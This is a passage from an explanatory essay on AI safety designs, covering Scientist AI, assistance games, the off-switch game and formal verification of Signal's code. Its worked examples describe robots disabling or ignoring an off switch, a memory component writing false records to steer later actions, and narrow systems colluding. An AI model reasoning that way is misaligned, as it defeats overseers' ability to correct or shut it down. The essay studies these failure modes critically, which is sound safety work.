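Such a system would still have a training objective, and a run-time task whenever someone asked it a question, but it would have no learned goal. A system can therefore carry out tasks without having any goal of its own. The island agents had no task and still took up projects, so withholding tasks doesn't stop a system from pursuing things.

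### Predicting an agent without being one

Suppose a language model has learned from written records of chess games. Given the first twenty moves of a game, it predicts White's next move, then Black's reply, and so on. Each player is trying to win, but the model's predictions favour neither, because training penalised it only for giving a low probability to the actual next move. If the record describes White as a beginner, a good prediction will include a beginner's blunders.

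In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus described text predictors as simulators that can produce many characters, and said the goals belong to the characters. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly holds that a model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed, because it doesn't prefer one outcome to another.

To predict a grandmaster's move in a new position, a model may have to work out which moves win, much as the grandmaster would. A program that plays the predicted moves then behaves as if it wants to win. Prediction still differs from pursuing a win, because a model that gets better at predicting beginners reproduces their blunders more accurately rather than winning more games. This difference offers little protection if the predicted character is dangerous. Most commercial models are also no longer pure predictors, because they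 have been trained with reinforcement learning.

### Dividing the work among services

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed in 2019 that people could get the benefits of general AI from many limited services instead of one general agent. The parcel company might use one system to forecast demand, another to plan routes and a third to steer. Each would stop when it finished its task, and none would need a goal that lasts beyond that task.

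*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* agrees that narrow systems may be safe enough if they have little knowledge or ability outside their speciality, but warns that several of them could collude. Even without collusion, the services together may steer towards an outcome that no single one pursues. The company as a whole keeps delivering parcels when roads close, although its demand forecaster does not pursue delivery. Dividing the work makes it easier to see what steers the system towards an outcome, provided that people still decide how the services fit together.

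### A system that explains instead of imitating

The most developed proposal for a goal-free system is Scientist AI, which a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* in February 2025. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, now develops it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Scientist AI* that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). They want to limit goal-directedness and affordances while making the system as intelligent as possible.

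The core of the design is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

The training data first goes through a step called contextualisation, which records direct measurements, proofs and the results of running code as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as a claim made by a particular person. The predictor then treats the truth of the claim as one possible explanation of why the person made it.

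Suppose a forum post claims that a herb cures colds. The predictor starts with a 10% probability that this is true, and estimates that such a post would appear with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the herb works is now

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.23.

A text predictor trained on many such posts might complete "this herb" with "cures colds" most of the time, because that is what people write. Scientist AI is meant to learn from the same posts without repeating their claims, and from people's threats and schemes without imitating them.

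The other main requirement is consequence-invariance. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that training must never reward or select a predictor for what happens in the world after it answers. The dataset is fixed before training starts, and the predictor improves only by explaining that data better. Separate code withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk.

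Scientist AI is still in development. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualisation must achieve but give no complete algorithm for it. In late July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale.

### How unlikely is a dangerous predictor?

Bengio and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that training will rarely produce a predictor with a hidden harmful aim. They sort all possible predictors into bands with similar scores on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training has favoured some predictors over others, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then, at any point in training,

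probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

These figures are invented, and the argument depends on the real ones being small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because they consider only harms that would require many coordinated false answers or extremely large errors. They expect C to be modest because training contains no signal that rewards harmful consequences.

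The case for a small R is fairly persuasive, but C is harder to judge. Training can strongly favour one of two equally good solutions for reasons nobody intended, as it did with the CoinRun agent. Consequence-invariance removes one reason for training to favour dangerous predictors, but others could remain. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and explicitly assume that any accidental favouring is limited. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case resting on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them.

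The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that people build around the predictor. It measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available data, so it gives no protection against hazards that the data doesn't reveal.

### A few lines of code

The parcel company could turn a good predictor into an agent with a short loop. For each available action, the code queries the predictor for the probability that the parcel will arrive if the robot takes that action. The robot takes the action with the highest probability, the code adds what the robot sees next to the query, and the loop repeats. If the probabilities are 0.7 for the bridge and 0.9 for a route through somebody's garden, the robot goes through the garden. The predictor hasn't changed, but the robot is now goal-directed. A cruder loop would query the predictor for what a successful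 agent would do next and have the robot do it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that users could do this, on purpose or by accident. It proposes using another copy of the predictor to block risky questions and answers, and adds that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

Even on this reply, a predictor can supply most of what an agent needs. The design still has an advantage because people can read the goal in the loop's code. But the goal may still be a bad one. The loop searches for whatever makes reaching the goal most likely, so it may choose a harmful route even if every probability is accurate and reported faithfully.

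### Will people settle for advice?

In 2016, gwern argued that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise. Waiting for a person to read each forecast and decide what to do slows an advisory system down. An agent can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run, so it may also become better at prediction. On this view, even people who would prefer a tool will come under pressure to build an agent.

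*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* replies that scientific research, at least, can proceed without agents. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment can help decide between them only if they predict different results, and it would settle the question if they predict opposite ones. A predictor can calculate how informative each of thousands of possible experiments would be, and people can then run the most informative ones after checking that they are safe.

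That answers gwern when the hard part of the work is thinking of the right experiment. It is less convincing for running a delivery fleet or defending a computer network, where waiting for a person could make the system too slow to be useful. As a compromise, people could set the task each morning and the system could plan only until evening, though a very capable planner could do a lot of damage in a day.

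Gwern's argument is about what people will build, not what is possible, and developers' behaviour so far supports it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* itself reports that the leading companies are concentrating on general agents, and LawZero says it is currently researching agentic extensions of Scientist AI. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* criticises the proposal for not addressing the consequences of success. One consequence is that a trustworthy predictor would also be an excellent component for other people's agents.

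### Forecasts that change the outcome

A predictor can influence the world without any loop, because people read its answers. Suppose customers will panic if a respected system forecasts that their bank will fail. If the system announces a 20% chance of failure, they stay calm and the true chance is 20%. If it announces 99%, they withdraw their money and the true chance is 99%. Either forecast would be correct once announced.

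If developers scored a system on how its forecasts turned out, it would have an incentive to announce 99%, because a ruined bank is easier to predict. Under the −log p penalty used for language models, the average penalty is 0.50 for the 20% forecast and only 0.06 for the 99% forecast. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match.

Consequence-invariance is meant to remove this incentive, since a predictor that trains only on fixed data gains nothing from the bank's collapse. Users can also ask how likely the collapse would be if nobody saw the answer. If several forecasts would each prove correct if given, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the surrounding code, which must follow written criteria that people can audit.

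These measures seem adequate within a single training run, but they would require unusual discipline from a company. Bengio and colleagues let developers add later events to the dataset for a future version, but not choose between versions by how accurate their forecasts proved in use, which is how most customers would want to choose. Choosing this way would select for predictors that make the world easier to predict.

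### Planning that enters through memory

Another way to avoid long-term goals is to train a robot on approval for one action at a time. Supervisors rate each action from 0 to 1 on its own merits, and the robot takes whichever action it predicts they will rate highest. It seems to have no reason to look further ahead.

But the robot needs a memory, because the best action often depends on something it saw an hour ago. Training must therefore adjust the memory component, which selects what to store, to raise the ratings of later actions as well as the next one. This gives the memory component a long-term training objective, even though the component that chooses actions is short-sighted.

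If the memory component becomes capable enough, it could start to steer the robot toward higher future ratings. Suppose a sign listing the door codes would raise the robot's rating by 0.1 on each of the next 100 deliveries, but nobody has asked for a sign. If the memory component falsely records that a supervisor did ask, the robot will put one up. It will get 0 for that action instead of 1 but gain 10 points later, so the false memory raises the total by 9 points. A memory component that aims for a high total would therefore produce it. The robot has in effect carried out a plan, although it chose every action for its immediate rating.

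This shows how planning could arise, but it may not. A weak memory component would only store useful facts, and nobody knows whether steering would appear before or after human-level ability. Developers could train the memory to help with only the next action, but the robot might then forget everything it needs later. They could also have supervisors rate the memories, but the supervisors would have to understand how the robot should store what it knows.

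Scientist AI avoids this problem by keeping no memory between questions. But a user who pastes earlier answers and new observations into each question gives it a memory.

### What competence requires

These designs all separate knowing how the world works from pursuing goals in it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the separation doesn't work in reverse, because an agent that is good at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model. Here, a world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another.

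The proof extracts these estimates from the agent's choices. For example, an observer may want to know how often a doorbell is answered. The observer has a robot turn left or right and then ring the bell on 100 separate visits. If it turns left, it succeeds if at most 60 rings are answered. If it turns right, it succeeds if more than 60 are. A competent robot chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. The observer repeats this with thresholds of 61, 62 and so on. If the robot switches from right to left when the threshold reaches 70, the chance of an answer is about 70%. The observer doesn't need to look inside the robot or have it report any beliefs.

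The theorem also limits the error. Let P be the true probability of some result, n the largest number of successive steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Then the estimate is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have more accurate world models. For rare events, however, the estimate can be badly wrong relative to a very small P.

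Richens and colleagues assume a world with finitely many situations, each reachable from every other, and with probabilities that do not change over time. They also assume that the agent can see the whole situation and never acts at random. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions about the agent, although the estimates recovered from agents that act at random are less accurate.

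The assumption of competence is also strong, because the agent must do reasonably well on every goal in the range. Richens and colleagues tested agents that didn't meet it in a simulated world with 20 situations and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. They also proved that an agent needs no world model if it only has to get the next outcome right.

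The goals in the theorem's proof are tasks that someone gives the agent at run time, so the theorem does not show that the agent has goals of its own. It also does not show that the agent uses its world model to plan.

It also doesn't imply that a good world model has goals. A complete table of the probabilities in Richens and colleagues' simulated world would be a perfect model of that world, but it would do nothing by itself. Ordinary planning software could use the table to find good actions for any well-defined objective, with no further experience of the world. Someone with an excellent predictor could therefore easily build an agent by adding planning software and an objective.

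## Can a system serve people without being told their objective?

Adding planning software to a predictor still requires an objective, and people are bad at writing objectives down. King Midas starved after wishing for everything he touched to turn to gold. One proposal is that, instead of asking people to state their objective, the system should assume they have one and learn it from what they say and do while it works for them.

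### A reward that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined this as a game, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and see each other's actions. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each possible value of θ, and revises it as it watches the human. The robot is not supposed to adopt the human's desires as its own, so if it learns that its owner wants coffee every morning, it should bring her coffee rather than start wanting coffee itself.

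"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02, and the robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, they are worth 1, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Because they share the reward, she has a reason to teach the robot what she prefers and it has a reason to learn, although the rules don't tell them to do either.

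### The off switch

A robot with a fixed objective, such as delivering parcels, has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't deliver them while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective would remove that reason. The robot in the paper has a plan, and it can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a person either allows it or switches the robot off.

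Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. A person who makes no mistakes would allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the person's decision gives it information about the plan that a random shutdown would not.

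People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is less than 2 once e passes 0.4, so the robot then does better by ignoring her. More generally, if the robot assigns probability p to its plan being good, and p is at least one half, waiting is better only when e is less than 1 − p. This means the person's chance of making a mistake must be lower than the robot's estimate of its own.

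| Robot's confidence in its plan | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless person | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting for a faultless person to decide, and loses by waiting for anyone who makes mistakes. Sometimes we want a robot not to wait, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But an overconfident robot would treat competent adults the same way. Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because it would then be poor at choosing which plans to propose, and the loss grows with the number of plans.

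Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a small chance of mishearing can remove the incentive to wait for a person's answer. Rob, a software assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob assigns equal probability to every value the hotel might have for her from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob waits for a perfectly reliable answer, she accepts with probability 0.9, and the average value when she accepts is 45, so waiting is worth 40.5. On these figures, if the chance of mishearing a yes as a no, or a no as a yes, is above about 1.2%, booking without her answer is the better choice.

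Neth also questions whether advanced systems would always value learning. A system that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may sometimes avoid evidence because the evidence could be misleading. A designer might have good reasons to build such a cautious system, but would then lose the guarantee that it defers.

### A builder that can't see the blueprint

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, because the robot has to plan while keeping track of many possible objectives. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the difficulty by an exponential factor, but later experiments still typically used fewer than 20 possible objectives. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible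 objectives.

A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. Both can move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 places and add or break blocks. They share a score, which rises by one point for each correct change and falls by one for each incorrect change. Some jobs, such as digging out a foundation that the person has outlined, require little knowledge of the blueprint, but decorating the house requires a great deal.

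A standard reinforcement learning method failed because the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong and lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly, but they warn that such an assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. Its network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search program uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions. Training takes far more games than people could play, so the researchers built a simulated person. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and combined imitation of their moves with some planning. Simulated people that only maximised the reward built much faster than real ones and predicted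 their moves poorly.

They compared the result with two assistants modelled on the early stages of training a language model. One had learned to predict what a builder would do next, and the other had also learned to imitate an expert human helper. With the simulated person, the averages were:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
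| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others.

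This is good evidence that an assistant can be useful without knowing the goal in advance, even when the number of possible goals is enormous. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than current methods for training language models, since there was no comparison with full training on human preferences. The game also provided an exact reward, which most real tasks lack, because a program could compare every block with the blueprint during training. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that one model could play the user while another judges whether the user's task is complete. The second model's judgment would then replace the blueprint as the measure of success.

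### When to ask

Language models can ask people what they want, but questions take time. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use an assistance game to decide when a question is worth asking. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model write several guesses at what the user means and weigh them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question under different guesses and estimates how much that answer would improve its actions.

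Suppose a customer tells the parcel robot to leave her box "somewhere safe". She is equally likely to mean the porch or the neighbour's house. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so a guess is worth 0.5 on average. If asking her takes 0.1 off the value, asking is worth 0.9. But if she can redirect the robot after a wrong guess, also at a loss of 0.1, guessing is worth 0.95, because she needs to correct it only half the time. The robot should therefore guess when she can correct it, and ask when a wrong guess would mean losing the box.

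In a simulated kitchen where users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for unfamiliar users and 58.8% for users it had been given as examples. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate question-answering test with a small model, REVOIR was the only method that needed less total clarification when users could correct its answers.

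Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave these models more reasoning effort, the models tended to ask fewer questions, apparently because they used the extra effort to improve their answers. More reasoning may therefore not be enough to make a system check what its user wants. However, language models simulated all the users in these experiments, and real users may answer less helpfully.

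### Conduct does not explain itself

To infer people's preferences from their behaviour, a robot needs a rule connecting the two, and its designers have to supply that rule or the data it is learned from. Suppose a customer always orders parcels at the last minute. She may enjoy the rush, or she may hate it and plan badly. Her orders fit both explanations, but a helpful robot would do opposite things in the two cases. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem.

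The rule can also be wrong about whether people are trying to teach. The robot in the office-supplies example treated the person's choice to make one paperclip and one staple as a message, but someone else might have made one of each without thinking. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which looks for assistance strategies that robots can compute while running, notes that other researchers have raised this doubt.

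A defender can reply that the rule need not be perfect. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot that estimates what a fallible person wants can do better than one that follows every order. This holds even if the robot's list of things the person might care about includes irrelevant ones, but if the list leaves something out, the robot obeys less than it should. For example, a parcel robot whose list omits noise may see no good reason for an order to stop at six in the morning and conclude that the order is a mistake.

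Mathematical guarantees depend on the same assumptions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient algorithms that let both players learn near-optimal behaviour over repeated rounds. Real people may not learn the way the human player's algorithm does, so an assistant paired with them could do worse.

### Whose wishes, and when?

The original game has one human, whose θ never changes, but a delivery robot has to deal with both a customer who wants her parcel at dawn and a neighbour who wants to sleep. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave groups with competing objectives to later work. Designers could tell the robot to maximise some combination of everyone's wishes, but they would have to choose the combination. Even a reasonable rule may not produce a consistent ranking, as in the example of the company board whose votes formed a cycle.

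People's wishes can change, which creates a different difficulty. If the robot serves whatever people want at the time, it may gain by making their wishes easier to satisfy, perhaps by persuading customers not to mind late parcels. Neth points out that a working off switch does not prevent this. If the robot instead serves the wishes people had at the start, as in the original game, it gains nothing from persuasion but ignores anyone who sincerely changes her mind. Designers could let θ change for some reasons and not others, but they would have to specify which reasons count.

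*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the deeper objection that if some values can't be measured against each other, the single function the robot is trying to learn does not exist. Even a robot that is uncertain which function a person has assumes that she has one. A partial reply is that the robot may only need to know which of a few actions she would object to. That works for choosing a route, but less well for trading one person's privacy against another's safety.

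### After the robot has learned enough

The robot loses its willingness to wait as it becomes certain, and learning is supposed to make it more certain. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this can cause trouble even before learning is finished. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to the Berkeley group of Stuart Russell, who co-invented the assistance game.

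Suppose the robot sees people reaching for its off switch and concludes that it has been pursuing the wrong objective. Two other objectives remain, and they are equally likely to be right. A compromise between them would be worth 4 whichever is right. If the robot shuts down, people will pursue the right objective themselves, which would be worth 6, so shutting down is better than compromising. But the robot could also disable the switch, watch people until it knows which objective is right, and then pursue it more effectively than they could. If that is worth 9, it is the robot's best option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information.

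One reply is that people object to losing control of a machine. If disabling the switch makes them worse off by more than 3, the robot should shut down after all. Another reply is that a robot that had really learned what people want would serve them well, so they would seldom need the switch.

Both replies assume that the robot's prior includes what people care about. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is. It would still learn about people's colour preferences, but nothing it learned would lead it to stop making paperclips. This seems to me the most serious weakness of the proposal, because whether the robot respects the off switch depends on the designers' assumptions, and people need the switch most when those assumptions are wrong.

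*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programming errors in the reward formula can remove a system's incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey recommends looking for systems whose obedience depends on fewer things being correct, such as one small verified module.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* keeps the assistance game but makes the shutdown instruction a separate part of what the person communicates. The person's preferences about shutdown do not depend on her preferences about the task, so a robot that knew exactly how she likes her parcels delivered would still have to find out whether she wanted it running.

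### What people still specify

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* ends by recommending that designers "not put a specific purpose into the machine at all", but it also gives the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward. The two are consistent if "specific" refers to what the person wants. The designer tells the robot to make whatever the person values, without telling it whether that is paperclips or staples.

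That instruction is a human-specified objective under the strict definition used for training methods, which counts only choices that state what a system should achieve. It is unusually open, which spares people from having to foresee every case, as Midas failed to do. But the designers also choose whom the robot serves, which objectives it considers possible and how it interprets people's behaviour, and these choices largely determine what it ends up pursuing.

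An engineer could try to prove that the robot always chooses the best action given its beliefs about the customer. To prove that the robot gives the customer what she wants, the engineer would also need a correct account of how her wishes lead to her behaviour, which he or she could not get by inspecting the robot's code.

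## What must a proof about an AI system contain?

Proving that the parcel robot always stops before the kerb is much easier than proving that it gives a customer what she wants. Suppose its top speed is 1 metre per second, it measures its distance from the kerb ten times a second, and it brakes whenever the reading is below 0.4 metres. The brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so it stops within 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25 metres. It travels at most 0.1 metres between readings. If it sets off at least 0.4 metres from the kerb, it therefore starts braking with at least 0.3 metres left and stops with at least 0.05 metres to spare.

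A proof like this needs six parts:

| Part | In the kerb example | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The distance to the kerb never reaches zero | There is no definite claim to prove |
| Exact description of the system | The braking rule, the top speed and the timing of the readings | The proof may describe a robot that behaves differently from the real one |
| Environment model | How well the brakes grip, and how accurate the sensor is | On wet leaves that halve the braking, the robot needs 0.5 metres and ends up in the road |
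| Derivation | The steps from these facts to the specification | The engineers have only a claim and some test results |
| Trusted checker | A person or program that confirms each step | A mistaken step can go unnoticed |
| Grounds for believing that the verified system is the deployed one | Evidence that the robots on the street run this program | After an update that delays braking until 0.2 metres, the proof is still valid but no longer about these robots |

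A derivation is a list of statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A, then B". David Hilbert gave this definition about a century ago, and *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates it. A simple program can check such a list, because checking it takes no understanding of what the statements are about.

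Proofs about real software have the same parts. Proofcraft's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, stops applications from learning information without authorisation. The announcement links to a list of the proof's assumptions. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs that cover every input that meets the stated preconditions.

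### The proof about Signal's code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof about libsignal, the code library behind the messaging app Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use Signal's encryption protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that wrote the proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof.

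The specification had to turn words such as "secret" into mathematics. Cryptographers have a standard way to do this for a single message. An attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encrypted copy of one and tries to tell which it is. Guessing works half the time, so the encryption counts as secret if no feasible attacker does noticeably better than that. Chaudhuri and colleagues needed properties that cover whole conversations:

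- **Handshake secrecy:** outsiders can't learn the key that two users agree on when they first make contact.
- **Authentication:** a message really comes from the person it seems to come from.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read yesterday's messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after a temporary break-in, the conversation becomes private again once the keys have changed.

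The researchers proved these properties for a compiled binary, the machine instructions that a processor runs. A proof about the source code would miss any fault that the compiler introduced when translating it into the binary. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that real vulnerabilities often hide in the gap between design and implementation. Proving properties of the binary required an exact description of what each instruction does on AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design that most phones use. In a separate project called Signal Shot, Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, is working with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify the protocol and its source code.

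The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million lines concern the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million show that the binary carries it out. Connecting the design to the machine code therefore took about four-fifths of the proof. (The web summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026), DeepMind's announcement, gives "over three million lines", which does not match the paper.)

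Nobody had to read all of this, because Lean's kernel checked it. But the kernel can't check whether the specification states what people want or whether the description of the processor is right. Those parts have to be trusted, and they come to about 26,000 lines, or one for every 250 lines of proof. ETV Bharat reports that human experts reviewed every specification, and that the agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to look at again.

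If the specification were too weak, faulty code could satisfy it. To test for this, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into separate copies of the code. For each copy, they obtained a machine-checked proof that it violated a security theorem. This is good evidence that the specification rules out those two bugs, but it may still allow others that the researchers didn't test.

### What the proof left out

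The paper's abstract says the researchers proved "key security properties" of libsignal, the code behind Signal's encryption. This is a narrower claim than the complete proof reported by Tom's Hardware. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives the most exact account of the limits. The binary was a small command-line program that uses libsignal, and the proof covers setting up two-person conversations and exchanging messages in them, but not group chats or key generation.

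Key generation matters because encryption gives no protection if an attacker can guess the key. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes how a faulty change to the Debian operating system's copy of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, once made keys guessable. A proof about the original OpenSSL would not have covered Debian's altered version.

The environment model in the Signal proof includes an attacker, and the guarantees depend on what that attacker can do. EconoTimes reports that the proofs for the message exchange cover attackers with ordinary computers and rely on assumptions about the basic cryptographic operations. Only handshake secrecy has a proof against a future quantum computer. That proof is symbolic, which means it assumes that nobody can read encrypted data without the right key. Symbolic proofs are simpler, but they can't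 reveal a weakness in the encryption itself.

The researchers used libsignal's code unmodified, but a phone runs a different binary, which contains Signal's app instead of the test program. Tom's Hardware points out that the proof probably would not catch code added to an app to copy people's messages. Such code could read a message before libsignal encrypted it, so the message would not be private even though every theorem about libsignal would still be true.

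### Proofs that nobody reads

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. An untrusted program can therefore find a proof and output a certificate, a record of the proof that a smaller, trusted program can check.

*Keel* (2026) applies this to small programs that users load into the core of an operating system. The system normally rejects any such program that its analysis can't show to be safe. With Keel, a safe program that fails this analysis can come with a certificate instead. The checker has a fixed limit on its work and rejects any certificate that would exceed it, since an attacker could otherwise use an endless check against the system. An earlier project with a similar aim ended after its proofs turned out to be very large.

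A checker can also have bugs. Lean has had some, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Much now depends on checkers being correct. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's developers ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the result.

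That theorem takes only a few lines to state once the standard definitions are in place, so mathematicians can easily confirm that Lean checked the right one. Confirming this is much harder for Signal, where the specifications and the description of the machine fill 26,000 lines.

AI has made proofs about software much cheaper. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), AI agents produced about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof for cryptographic code, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of code. Lean suits language models because it gives them clear goals and catches most of their errors. DeepMind's verification of Signal's code took four weeks, but Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* notes that DeepMind has not disclosed the cost and was able to build on earlier verification by Signal.

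These projects still depend on people to supply specifications and to confirm which code the proof covers. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes a system that verifies a library within hours, but only after someone has given it a statement of what each main function should do and a set of trusted facts. The system verified the portable version of an encryption library called chacha20 but not the faster versions for particular processors, so computers that use those versions are running unverified code.

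*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a method that translates source code into Lean and then uses AI systems to complete the proofs. The method therefore also relies on the translation being faithful. CyberScoop reports that Apple could not verify every aspect of its cryptographic code and used conventional testing for the rest.

Chaudhuri and colleagues write that once proofs become easy to produce, the hard question is what to prove. They spent most of their effort on specifications, and found that writing specifications for real code also tested the published research on the protocol.

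### Why weights are harder than code

An exact description is easier to get for a neural network than for libsignal, because the network is a known formula and its developers have its weights. The main difficulty is writing the specification.

Programmers write code in parts that have separate jobs. For example, one function derives a key and another encrypts a message with it. An engineer can specify each function, prove that it meets its specification, and then use those results in a proof about the whole program. If a proof fails, the engineer knows which function to examine.

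A neural network's weights come with no account of what each part should do, because training adjusts them all together. Nobody can state what the 4,000th unit in the fifth layer of the parcel robot's vision network is supposed to output. Researchers can still prove some properties of small networks, but they usually have to specify the network's overall behaviour and analyse all its parts together.

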